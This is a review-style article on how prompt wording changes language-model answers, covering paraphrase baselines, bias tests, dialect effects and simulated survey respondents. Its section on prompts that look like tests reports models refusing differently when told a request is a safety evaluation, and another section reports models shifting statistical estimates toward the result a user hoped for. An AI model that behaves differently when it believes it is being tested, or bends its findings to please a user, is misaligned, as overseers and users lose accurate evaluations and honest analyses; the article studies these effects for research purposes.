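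The two studies differ in many ways, so they don't strictly contradict each other. An especially important difference may be how much their changes to a prompt can alter its meaning. Qin and colleagues made changes such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", which can hardly alter the meaning at all. Paraphrasing a prompt by translating it through two other languages can alter it much more. If larger models respond to small changes in meaning but not to trivial changes in form, they would look more stable in Qin and colleagues' study and less stable in the other. Making both kinds of change with the same models and the same measure would test this explanation.

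### Creative tasks and agents

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, concludes that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but still react to phrasing, the requested format, the structure of the conversation and the available tools. It treats this sensitivity separately from requests that leave out necessary information.

In November 2026, *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7, by asking them to describe a creature on another planet. The score counts how many of ten biological features, such as how the creature moves or senses its surroundings, differ in kind from those typical of animals on Earth. Scores depended on the prompt's wording in a paraphrase analysis, so *AlienBench* averages them over six prompts. Some of these prompts add conditions such as darkness or strong gravity, so they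 are not all paraphrases of the same request. Scores also rise with the length of the description, because any feature it leaves out counts as typical. A wording that draws longer descriptions could therefore raise the score without making the model's ideas any stranger.

For *agents*, models that carry out tasks with software tools, wording can affect actions as well as text. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, gave three Qwen3 models 52 harmless tasks in Korean, each in six forms. Qwen3-8B completed 12% of the tasks when the request was neutral, 67% when it was more polite, and 94% when the user offered to take responsibility for the outcome. Qwen3-32B was the best on neutral requests, but Qwen3-8B was the best on average across all six forms. The models' rates of unsafe tool use on harmful requests also varied with the form, so a safety test with a single phrasing can miss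 failures.

Each form except the neutral one adds a fixed opening that conveys a social cue, such as politeness, authority or urgency, so the forms are not pure paraphrases. Native speakers rated the versions as preserving the intent, but an offer to take responsibility also gives the model new information about the situation. Someone who says that a task is urgent may want the agent to work differently from someone who doesn't. Kim's polite form comes closest to changing only the wording, but it is still a compound treatment because it also makes the request longer. It raised completion by 56 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 15 for Qwen3-14B and 4 for Qwen3-32B.

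## Experiments that edit one factor and compare with a paraphrase

Sometimes a researcher can't avoid a compound treatment, such as Kim's requests, which were longer as well as more polite. The researcher can then make a second edit of the same size that should not affect the answers, and check whether the first edit changes them more.

*Counterfactual prompting* means changing only one attribute in a prompt and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Researchers often use it to look for bias. Yang and colleagues took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, and left out any in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. When they swapped all the gendered words, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions.

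The changes after the gender swap may not reflect gender bias, because the model also changed its answer to 14.1% of the questions when GPT-5.2 reworded one sentence and left the gender the same. If the swap had no more effect than the paraphrase, the two rates would still differ by at least this much by chance about 27% of the time (p = 0.27). A larger version with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04). This is some evidence that gender affects the larger model's answers, but most of the changes after the swap would probably have occurred after any small edit.

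### Matching the size of the edit

The comparison is fair only if both edits change about the same amount of text. Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient cases to different degrees and asked Llama-3.1-8B whether each patient could manage at home. The answer changed in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite could therefore hide a real effect of gender. If the gender edit changed much more text than the paraphrase, the comparison could show an effect that doesn't exist.

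For each edit, they calculated the share of tokens it changed and told GPT-5.2 to write a paraphrase that changed the same share. GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts to get within half a percentage point of that target. If it failed, they kept the closest attempt that did not exceed the target. In one case, the gender swap changed one of 58 tokens, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

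This worked for 98% of the gender edits but not for heavy rewrites. When the target was to change more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came close enough, and all the others changed too little text. Smaller paraphrases tend to have smaller effects, so these misses make it easier for the edit under study to appear to have a larger effect than rewording alone.

### Measuring how far the answers move

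The *flip rate* is the share of prompts for which the model's answer changes. It does not count shifts in probability that leave the top answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

Yang and colleagues therefore also compared the probabilities themselves. Let P be the model's probabilities for the possible answers before the edit, Q those after it, and M the average of the two. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL) and the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) are

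$$KL(P\|Q) = \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}, \qquad JSD = \tfrac12 KL(P\|M) + \tfrac12 KL(Q\|M)$$

With base-2 logarithms, JSD is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. The fall from 95% to 85% gives a JSD of about 0.02.

For each prompt p, they measured the distance d between the answers before and after the targeted edit p′, and subtracted the distance for the paraphrase p″:

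$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

A paired t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some cases are so borderline that any edit changes the model's output, and the subtraction removes much of that variation. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so they tested it by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same prompts and recalculating the gap between the two edits each time.

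In simulations with effects of known size, JSD and KL detected moderate effects that the flip rate mostly missed. However, both need the model's next-token probabilities, which some companies do not release and which reveal little about a long free-form answer.

### The MedPerturb re-analysis

In 2025, Gourabathina and colleagues published MedPerturb, a set of patient cases with versions that change the patient's gender or style of writing. They reported that these changes influenced language models' treatment decisions more than they influenced human experts' decisions. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 100 cases with two Llama-3.1 models and added paraphrases for comparison.

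The models answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic or emergency department, and needed resources such as lab tests. There were four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "maybe" and "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations and "really". Combining the three questions and four edits with five measures of change and two models gave 120 tests. To allow for this many tests, a result counted as significant only if p was below about 0.004.

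Only five tests were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. The five measures are all calculated from the same answers, and these five results come from just two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The largest effect was on the question about managing at home, where colourful language flipped the answer 17 percentage points more often than the matched paraphrase did. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question.

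Yang and colleagues also tried an easier comparison, with the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. They drew ten answers per prompt and tested whether the edited prompt's answers differed from the original's by more than this sampling noise. The table counts the combinations of question and model, out of six, in which each edit exceeded the comparison:

| Edit | Exceeds sampling noise | Exceeds matched paraphrase |
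|---|---|---|
| Swap gender | 2 | 0 |
| Remove gender | 0 | 0 |
| Add uncertainty | 6 | 0 |
| Add colourful language | 6 | 2 |

Fourteen combinations exceed sampling noise, but 12 of them fail the comparison with the paraphrase. A study that controlled only for randomness in the answers would have reported 14 effects instead of two. Part of the drop may come from differences between the two tests. The noise test uses sampled answers, while the paraphrase test relies mostly on probabilities and is also more demanding in form. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much each difference contributes.

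Two checks tested the method. The first swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. The second asked the same question after adding one year to the patient's age, which should make no difference. For the smaller model, four of the five measures detected no more change than after a paraphrase, and the fifth, KL divergence, was barely significant (p = 0.046). So the method detects a very large effect and raises few false alarms, but neither check shows how well it would detect a modest effect in 100 cases.

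### Why direction can reveal what flip rates hide

Suppose a paraphrase changes a model's answer for 14 of 100 biographies, seven times from "professor" to "nurse" and seven times the other way. Changing the person's gender to female also changes 14 answers, but 12 go from "professor" to "nurse" and two go the other way. Both flip rates are 14%, but if each change were equally likely to go either way, a split as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur only about 1% of the time.

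Distance measures such as JSD have the same weakness, because they measure how far an answer moved but not in which direction. Suppose a paraphrase shifts a model's score by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a gender swap does the same but also lowers every score by 0.3. The average squared shift is then 1 for the paraphrase and 1.09 for the swap. With 919 prompts and independent, normally distributed noise, that gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The gap between the average signed shifts is 0.3, about 6.4 times its standard error.

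Yang and colleagues used this approach on Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, and asked two Qwen3 models which profession each person had. The outcome y was the log-odds of "professor", the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "nurse". They then fitted

$$y_{\text{swapped}} - y_{\text{paraphrased}} = \beta d + \varepsilon$$

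where d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. Half the swaps go each way, so an effect that every swap has in common, whatever its direction, cancels out.

The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models, and chance can't plausibly explain it. Making the person female therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. But the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for the swap than for the paraphrase. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer. In this task, the bias would matter mainly for close calls, or in a system that used the probabilities to rank people.

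A consistent shift in one direction is not enough to show that the edited factor matters, because a paraphrase can also push answers one way. Yang and colleagues found this when they repeated Q-Pain, an older test of whether a patient's race and gender affect decisions about pain treatment. With GPT-2 Large, the model in the original study, five of 28 comparisons between demographic groups showed a significant difference in the average probability of denying treatment, but 18 of the 28 matched paraphrases also shifted that average significantly. In a separate regression, changing the patient from White to Asian appeared to have an effect when compared with adding a fixed, irrelevant sentence to the prompt, but not when compared with a matched paraphrase.

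This makes Yang and colleagues' result on DiscrimEval harder to interpret. DiscrimEval is a set of hypothetical decisions about people. They used 70 of these decisions and compared 14 profiles with a White man aged 60. Changing his race to Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. For both models, none of the 14 changes had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase.

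However, these tests measured only the size of the change. Yang and colleagues did not use the signed regression here because the profiles are separate categories, not opposite directions of one edit. All four changes of race pushed the larger model towards "yes", by 0.69 to 1.00, a consistent shift of the kind that unsigned tests detect poorly. Settling the matter would require checking whether the paraphrases pushed the answers towards "yes" by a similar amount. The re-analysis doesn't contradict the original finding of discrimination, which concerned another model, Claude 2.0.

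### What the baseline identifies

The comparison shows whether one kind of edit changes the answers more than a rewording of equal size, on average across the versions the researchers used. It does not isolate the attribute, because the colourful edit added emotion, exclamation marks and extra words together, and each could have contributed to its effect.

A null result does not rule out an effect. In the first MedQA comparison, the gap was 0.8 percentage points, and the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 points. A gender swap could therefore still flip answers at a rate about 3 percentage points higher than a paraphrase does. The MedPerturb tests had about a ninth as many cases, so they could miss even larger effects.

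The paraphrases can also make the test too strict. Changing a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache" may suggest a little more pain, and a careful doctor might give different advice. Any such change in meaning increases the effect of the paraphrases, so the gender swap needs a larger effect to exceed it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also affects estimates of articulation sensitivity.

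The comparison also does not show whether a model should respond to an edit. A patient who writes "I think it started on Monday" gives less certain information than one who writes "it started on Monday", so different advice could be reasonable.

### Prompts that look like tests

Safety researchers face a similar problem when testing whether models behave differently under evaluation. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) took 20 requests, from harmless to dangerous, and worded each in two ways. Before each request they placed one of three openings, which described it as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. Each model answered all six versions of each request seven times, for 840 answers per model.

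The third opening is a neutral reference. Llama-3.1-8B refused 24.6 percentage points more often with the live opening than with the neutral one, and 19.6 points less often with the evaluation opening than with the live one. The evaluation opening therefore also raised refusals above neutral, by about 5 points. Without the neutral opening, we might wrongly conclude that the model becomes less cautious when it is being tested.

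OLMo-3-7B-Instruct had the opposite pattern. It refused 59.3% of the time with the evaluation opening, 55.0% with the live one and 47.5% with the neutral one. The gap between evaluation and neutral is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but the gap between evaluation and live could be. Its base model refused more often with the live opening (36.4%) than with the evaluation opening (25.7%). Further training seems to have changed how the model responds to the cue, but the evidence for this change in refusals comes from 20 requests and is borderline (p = 0.05).

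Using two paraphrases of every request keeps the results from depending on a single wording, but it doesn't show that the openings matter more than the paraphrases. Burnat and Davidson planned to compare the two effects directly but left that for a larger study with 480 requests. They also used only one version of each opening, and "internal safety evaluation" mentions safety as well as testing. A model might refuse more because the word "safety" appears. An opening that described a test of general knowledge would help to separate the effect of mentioning a test from the effect of mentioning safety.

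Burnat and Davidson hid the opening from the model that classified the answers, so the opening could not directly influence the labels. With Llama Guard as a second judge, OLMo still gave the fewest harmful answers under evaluation, but most differences between model families were no longer significant. Llama Guard sometimes marked a refusal as unsafe because it named the dangerous topic, while the first judge checked whether the answer actually helped with the request.

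### Prompts that imply a desired result

In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) varied what the user hoped to find. They simulated monthly prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so that they knew the true effect of the mergers. The mergers eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in three others, an average of about 4.2%. The increase built up slowly, so a sound analysis that averaged over the whole period would find around 2%.

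Fourteen models that could run statistical code received the data. One prompt asked the model to "determine" whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. A second said the user wanted to show that they do, and a third said the user wanted to show that they do not. Each model answered each prompt 30 times, except the Gemini models, which answered each 15 times.

Among the models that did best with the neutral prompt, estimates tended to rise when the user wanted an increase and fall towards zero when the user wanted no increase. Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed an especially large fall. Allen and Peterson saw the same pattern when they relabelled the hospitals as shops and the prices as revenue. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

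Some models also changed their methods. Few analyses allowed for the slow build-up of the effect, and those that did came mostly from leading models whose user wanted to show an increase. Allowing for the build-up gives a larger estimate, but it was also the right choice, so a reader who saw only that analysis would have no reason to object.

Allen and Peterson had no paraphrase baseline and used only one wording for each goal, so ordinary sensitivity to wording could account for some of the movement in the estimates. It doesn't explain the direction well, because the two prompts that state a goal are nearly identical apart from "did not", yet they moved the estimates in opposite directions, each towards the result the user wanted. Testing several paraphrases of each goal would show how reliable this pattern is.

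These prompts arguably express different intents as well. Someone who wants to show that prices rose is asking for an argument, while someone who wants to determine the effect is asking for an estimate. A model that treats the two requests alike may have misunderstood one of them. Allen and Peterson accept that a helpful model could present its findings more sympathetically or suggest other analyses, but argue that the estimate should stay the same.

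### The same content in different dialects

Dialect is an aspect of wording that carries information about the writer. Since the 1960s, linguists have studied reactions to dialect with the *matched-guise* technique, in which people judge speakers who say the same thing in different languages or dialects. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique for language models and found that the models associated texts in African American Vernacular English with more negative adjectives than they did texts with the same meaning in Standard American English.

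Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, extended the test to Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. They used 260 sentences in all four varieties and asked ten open models to describe the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. For each adjective, such as "reliable" or "messy", they measured how much its log-probability changed when the sentence was not in Standard American English.

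As a baseline, they also replaced the sentence in dialect with a trivial preference, such as liking red instead of blue, and measured how much the same probabilities changed. The changes from dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large. As with the biographies, the direction of the changes is stronger evidence than their size. AAVE made negative adjectives more likely in all ten models for roommates and in nine of ten for neighbours, while Nigerian Standard English did so in no model in either setting.

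Some of these changes may have little to do with prejudice. Nigerian Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for roommates, and by almost the same amount. A variety that raises the probability of all the listed adjectives will seem to attract negative ones. Subtracting the average change for positive adjectives from the average change for negative ones gives a better indication of bias:

| Variety | Tenant | Neighbour | Roommate |
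|---|---|---|---|
| AAVE | +0.25 | +0.31 | +0.25 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.04 |
| Nigerian Standard English | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.20 |

By this measure, the models clearly penalise AAVE, slightly penalise Nigerian Pidgin, and favour Nigerian Standard English in every setting. Abdullah and Orji instead conclude that the models penalise Nigerian Standard English in the neighbour and roommate settings, because the average change in likelihood over all adjectives is negative there. But it is negative mainly because unfavourable adjectives became less likely, which is good for the writer.

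The varieties also differ in how familiar they are to the models. Average *perplexity*, which is higher for text that a model predicts less well, was 243 for AAVE, 195 for Nigerian Pidgin, 71 for Standard American English and 46 for Nigerian Standard English. The models used more negative adjectives for the less predictable varieties, but with only four varieties we can't tell whether they were reacting to the writer's apparent background or to unusual text.

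Matching the texts' length doesn't solve this. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes 2,400 pairs of texts in standard Vietnamese and a dialect. The dialect versions were on average 1% shorter but had about twice the perplexity. A good baseline for a dialect edit would therefore be a paraphrase in the standard language that is equally hard to predict, perhaps with rare words or unusual word order.

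The size of a measured dialect gap can depend on how researchers ask for the judgement. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same intent in AAVE and Standard American English. The gap between the ratings for the two dialects was larger when both tweets were in one prompt than when the model rated them separately, and naming the dialects made it larger still. In a shared prompt, dialect is the main thing that distinguishes the tweets. Rating them together also resembles a decision between two job applicants more closely than rating them separately does. A gap on some traits, such as sophistication, may partly describe the wording itself, but a gap on intelligence is harder to justify that way.

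Researchers can also separate how people write from what they say about themselves. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia on sensitive topics. Some prompts described the user, for example as a Black man, and then gave the instruction in standard English. Others omitted the description and gave the instruction in AAVE or Singaporean English. Describing the user as Black made refusals more common, while the dialect instructions reduced them almost to zero.

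The two cues clearly have different effects, but dialect may not explain the effect of the second. In the AAVE instruction, the user opens with "Yo", says they need help and asks for a "quick" answer, whereas the plain instruction is just a request for a short response. There was only one instruction per dialect, so averaging over thousands of sentence openings can't remove the effects of each instruction's particular wording. A casual request for quick help in standard English would be the natural baseline.

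In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's race: a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit label. They added these cues to requests for medical, salary and legal advice, and measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given to the same request without a cue. If the cues all worked by signalling the user's race to the model, they should shift the same answers in the same way.

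The shifts caused by different cues agreed only in part. For Black users, the shifts caused by AAVE had an average correlation of 0.49 with those caused by the other cues. Across all cues, shifts for the same race but different cues had a correlation of about 0.66, compared with 0.98 for different races with the same cue. The way a prompt signalled race therefore affected the answers more than which race it signalled. These figures may overstate the agreement, because noise in the shared no-cue answers raises all the correlations. Names and earlier conversations showed little or no average gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often showed one. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, the direction of the gap depended on the cue.

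## Experiments that supply what the prompt left out

An edit to a prompt can also change the answer by changing what the model assumes about things the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a shopper would buy a box of cereal at $3, then asks again at $9. Neither prompt gives the prices of other cereals, and a model trained on ordinary text may assume that those cost more too when this one costs $9. A paraphrase baseline can't reveal this, because a paraphrase keeps the price the same. Researchers can instead supply the missing information and see how the answers change.

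### Simulated shoppers

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied this problem in market research, where some firms now use language models in place of survey respondents. They chose 40 grocery and household products and gave each 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a customer deciding whether to buy a product at one of these prices. They collected 50 answers for each of the 440 product-price combinations. They also surveyed 1,000 people in the United States, who each considered all 40 products at randomly chosen prices.

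People were less willing to buy as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more as the price rose from zero, then less as it rose further, so their demand curve had an inverted U shape.

To see which unstated details the model might fill in, Gui and Toubia gave it the current price and left another fact blank. In one prompt the model filled in what the customer had paid last time, in another the price of a rival brand, and in a third the number of days until the product expired. All three rose with the stated price. These are sensible guesses about an ordinary shop, where a very cheap yogurt may be close to its expiry date. But in an experiment with people, changing the stated price can't change what a respondent paid last month. It can change what a simulated customer paid, because the model generates that customer's past from the prompt.

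If Y is whether the customer buys, D the price, and U everything else that affects the decision, a simple model of demand is Y = βD + U. The slope that a researcher would estimate from the simulated answers is then

$$\hat b = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(U,D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D)}$$

The second term is zero if price is unrelated to everything else, as in a randomised experiment.

An invented example shows how this confounding could produce an inverted U. Suppose each extra dollar lowers the chance of a purchase by 5 percentage points when nothing else changes. For each extra dollar, the model's responses also reflect a rival's price that is 80 cents higher, which adds 3.2 points, and a shelf life that is three days longer, which adds 3 points. The chance of a purchase then rises by 1.2 points per dollar. If the assumed shelf life stops increasing above a certain price, the chance falls by 1.8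 points per dollar beyond that price, which produces the inverted U.

Gui and Toubia asked the model about rival prices and expiry dates in separate prompts from the purchase question. Their results show what the model assumes when asked, but don't show that the same assumptions determined its purchases. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) repeated the simulation with GPT-4o and had the model reason before answering. The model's written reasoning suggested that it often treated a price of zero as an error and declined to buy. This could explain the low demand at zero, but Gui and Toubia's demand curve kept its shape when they left that price out.

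### Why more detail helps and then harms

One possible remedy is to state the missing facts in the prompt. When Gui and Toubia gave each simulated customer an age, income, household and other demographic details, the demand curve moved closer to the human one but still didn't match it. For Coca-Cola, they also fixed the price of a competing product at $8.26, Coca-Cola's regular price. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost $8.26 or less and never when it cost more.

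Real shoppers vary more, and many don't check the rival's price at all. Psychologists use the term *focalism* for giving too much weight to whatever a question draws attention to. In the formula, stating the rival's price removes part of the unwanted second term, but it can also change β, the effect the researcher wants to measure. Analysts of human data avoid this problem because they adjust for such facts after people have decided.

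Gui and Toubia measured the trade-off with *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset on more than 2,000 people who had taken part in a repeat of the pricing study and answered hundreds of other questions. They added these people's traits to the prompt in 12 steps. The *mean absolute error* is the average gap between the simulated and actual probabilities of purchase.

| Traits in the prompt | Number of traits | Mean absolute error |
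|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 14 | 0.225 |
| Plus how easily the person spends money | 15 | 0.097 |
| Plus two measures of impatience | 17 | 0.099 |
| Plus risk aversion | 18 | 0.141 |
| Plus seven more traits, from loss aversion to environmental attitudes | 25 | 0.203 |
| Plus five personality traits | 30 | 0.193 |

Adding one trait more than halved the error, but adding more undid most of the gain. Gui and Toubia suggest focalism as the reason, but they added the traits in only one order, so which traits they added may matter more than how many. How easily someone spends money is directly relevant to purchases, but a score for risk aversion in lotteries is little help in predicting whether they will buy paper towels. Repeating the test with the traits in random order would help separate these explanations.

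In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated opinion surveys and conversations. They call the underlying problem *user drift*. Suppose two health coaches each talk to a simulated 30-year-old man, and one coach uses more technical language. The model may play a serious athlete with the technical coach and a less active man with the other. If the second man is happier with the advice, that may be only because he is easier to please.

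Let L be the traits stated in the prompt, X the person's full set of traits, and A the version of the coach. A randomised experiment and a simulation then average over different people:

$$\text{experiment: } \sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, X=x]\,P(x \mid L)$$

$$\text{simulation: } \sum_x E[Y \mid A=a, X=x]\,P(x \mid A=a, L)$$

In the experiment, both coaches meet the same mix of people. In the simulation, the mix can depend on the coach.

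To detect drift, Lin, Yun and colleagues asked the simulated people about things the treatment should not change, such as race and citizenship. Epidemiologists call such measures *negative control outcomes*. Before any adjustment, the answers differed noticeably between treatments for most models. In the opinion survey, stating region, income, education and marital status widened this gap for several models. Adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the survey topic then reduced it.

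Some of the control questions Lin, Yun and colleagues used are less convincing than race. In the survey, the treatment was a leading statement on a political issue, and the controls included opinions on related issues, which such a statement might change in real people too. The researchers also had no human experiment for comparison. They show that the simulated groups became more alike and that the estimated effects stabilized, which doesn't guarantee that the estimates became correct.

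### When one prompt stands for two questions

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to prompts that could be asking more than one thing. They define a *prompting strategy* as a function s that turns each question q into a prompt. The strategy is *ambiguous* if two questions with different correct answers become the same prompt. In their example, "The product is priced at $5" could introduce either of these questions:

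- What would the customer do if an experimenter set the price to $5?
- What does a customer do when the price happens to be $5?

The first answer is P(Y | do(D = 5)) and the second is P(Y | D = 5). A confounder, such as an approaching expiry date, makes them differ.

The proof that no model can answer both questions correctly takes two lines. Let f be the model, and let a₁ and a₂ be the correct answers to q₁ and q₂, with a₁ ≠ a₂. If both questions become the prompt p and the model answers the first correctly, then

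$$f(s(q_2)) = f(p) = f(s(q_1)) = a_1 \neq a_2$$

A person who received the same note from two people with different questions would face the same problem, since nothing in this proof is specific to language models. Choosing answers at random doesn't help either, because one response distribution can't match two different purchase probabilities. A single answer can at best fit the more common meaning, as with the prompt that 70% of its senders meant one way and 30% another.

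The proof assumes that the model gives one answer per prompt and that the answer must fit one question. A model could instead cover both readings or ask which one the user meant. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* describes models that list up to five interpretations, each with its own answer. However, a model may lack the knowledge to list every interpretation, as in the Jungle Book example from Tang and colleagues. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models rarely ask even when they recognise an ambiguity.

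Gui and Toubia told the model to fill in the blank "without any extra text", which ruled out both workarounds. The proof therefore applies to their simulations, but it doesn't show that a model that can reply freely must fail when a prompt is ambiguous.

Adding detail to a prompt doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Gui and Toubia describe a customer who has read an article about sugar and health, then sees a 12-pack of Coke with its sugar content and a price of $4.99. The experimenter might have varied the price, the article or the sugar label. Each experiment would answer a different causal question, and the longer prompt fits all three.

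### Describing the experiment in the prompt

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model how the experiment works, which they call *unblinding*. They originally told the model that it was a customer. In the new prompt, they tell it that it is an expert predicting what a customer will do, that the price was drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation.

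Without further training, this reduced GPT-4o-mini's mean absolute error from 0.532 to 0.397. The original error was worse than always guessing a 50% chance of purchase, which would give an error of at most 0.5. Across a range of OpenAI models up to GPT-4.1, the improvement varied from 1% to more than 60%.

Gui and Toubia also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, which means training it further, on their human survey. They trained it on three groups of products and tested it on a fourth, such as drinks or household supplies. In a second version they mixed in 10,000 records of purchases on Amazon, which contain no cases where a customer decided not to buy. The table gives the error with each kind of instruction:

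| Further training | Tested without the design | Tested with the design |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, without the design | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, with the design | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, without the design | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, with the design | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Training on human answers helped far more than describing the design. It reduced the error to 0.134 even though the prompts were still ambiguous. This is consistent with the proof, because the test included only questions from the experiment and the model could learn to interpret every prompt that way. Describing the design in both training and testing reduced the error further, to 0.113.

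The description mattered most with the mixed data. Without it, adding the Amazon records raised the error from 0.134 to 0.233. When Gui and Toubia described the design throughout, the error was 0.120, almost as low as with the description and no Amazon records. In that case, the description may have worked partly as a label that marked which examples came from the survey, and an arbitrary tag might have worked as well. But the description also cut the error from 0.233 to 0.126 for a model trained without it, which a meaningless tag would be less likely to do.

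The new instruction is a compound treatment. It also changes the model's role from customer to expert and states a price range whose midpoint is the product's regular price. Either change might improve predictions even if the randomisation had no effect on the model's answers.

Kong and colleagues' version helps with this problem. They kept the original customer role and added an introduction saying that the study varied prices from 0% to 200% of the regular price, without giving the regular price in dollars. All five models they tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, reproduced the human demand curve only with the introduction. With it, GPT-4o's purchases fell steadily from nearly 100% at the lowest prices to about 40% at the highest, and its reasoning now treated a product priced at zero as free.

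Describing an experiment to a model isn't always enough to reproduce human results. Kong and colleagues also simulated a crowdfunding experiment in which inventors could promise investors a bonus if a project failed to get funding. People funded good inventions more often when inventors chose whether to offer the bonus than when chance decided. GPT-4o produced the opposite result both with and without a description of the experiment. It matched the human result only after Kong and colleagues told it to calculate probabilities and compare expected payoffs. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 needed only the description. Missing context may therefore not be the cause when a model gives a poor answer to a fully described problem.

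Unblinding also conflicts with *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), which recommends that simulated participants not know the hypothesis or the design, because a model that recognises a famous experiment may act out the expected result. Economics textbooks teach the law of demand, so a model told that prices vary randomly could produce a falling demand curve without predicting anyone's behaviour. Gui and Toubia's error measure is better evidence than the shape of the curve, because it compares purchase probabilities for each product and price. Their instruction also tells the model about the design as a forecaster while keeping the simulated customer unaware of it.

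An experiment can also put the comparison inside a single prompt. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tests AI shopping assistants by showing them two fully described products and changing the price of only one. The assistant doesn't have to infer the other product's price because the prompt states it, but it may still take a higher price as a sign of quality. Showing both prices suits an assistant whose job is to compare products, but it would bring back focalism in a simulation of shoppers who seldom compare.

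### Irrelevant details in an open question

A model can also use an irrelevant detail to fill a gap. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, asked models to supply the missing pronoun in sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager." The year gives no information about gender, yet it changed the probabilities that many models gave to "he" and "she".

McMilin's explanation is *selection bias*. Suppose a source such as Wikipedia includes fewer women from earlier periods. Both the date and a person's gender then affect whether the source includes that person:

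date → included in the text ← gender

Date and gender are unrelated in the whole population but related among the people who appear in the text. Both affect whether a person appears there, and the model learns only from people who do. This differs from confounding, in which the variables share a cause.

When a sentence makes the gender clear, the model can use that information and need not rely much on the date. McMilin tested this with sentences about a doctor who tells someone that they "would be at risk without the vaccination". For one version of GPT-3.5, moving from the earliest date to the latest changed the probability of a female pronoun by at most 0.1 percentage points when the doctor spoke to a man or a woman, but by 10.3 points when the doctor spoke to "the patient".

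This contrast suggests testing for missing information by changing an irrelevant detail and seeing whether the answer changes. McMilin tried this on 480 sentences, flagging a sentence as underspecified if changing the date moved the probability by more than half a point. With the same version of GPT-3.5, the test flagged 74% of the underspecified sentences and 5% of the others. It was less dependable with other models. With RoBERTa-large, an older model, it did about as well on these sentences but barely better than chance on a simpler set.

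McMilin couldn't inspect the training data, so the selection mechanism remains a hypothesis. If dates and pronouns were linked in the text for some other reason, we would expect much the same behaviour. The difference between clear and unclear sentences doesn't depend on where the link came from.

### Whether full instructions reduce sensitivity to wording

Paraphrases may also change answers because the prompt is underspecified. If a prompt doesn't say what the task is, the model may infer a different task from each wording. Researchers would then measure high articulation sensitivity even in a model that responds consistently when the request is clear.

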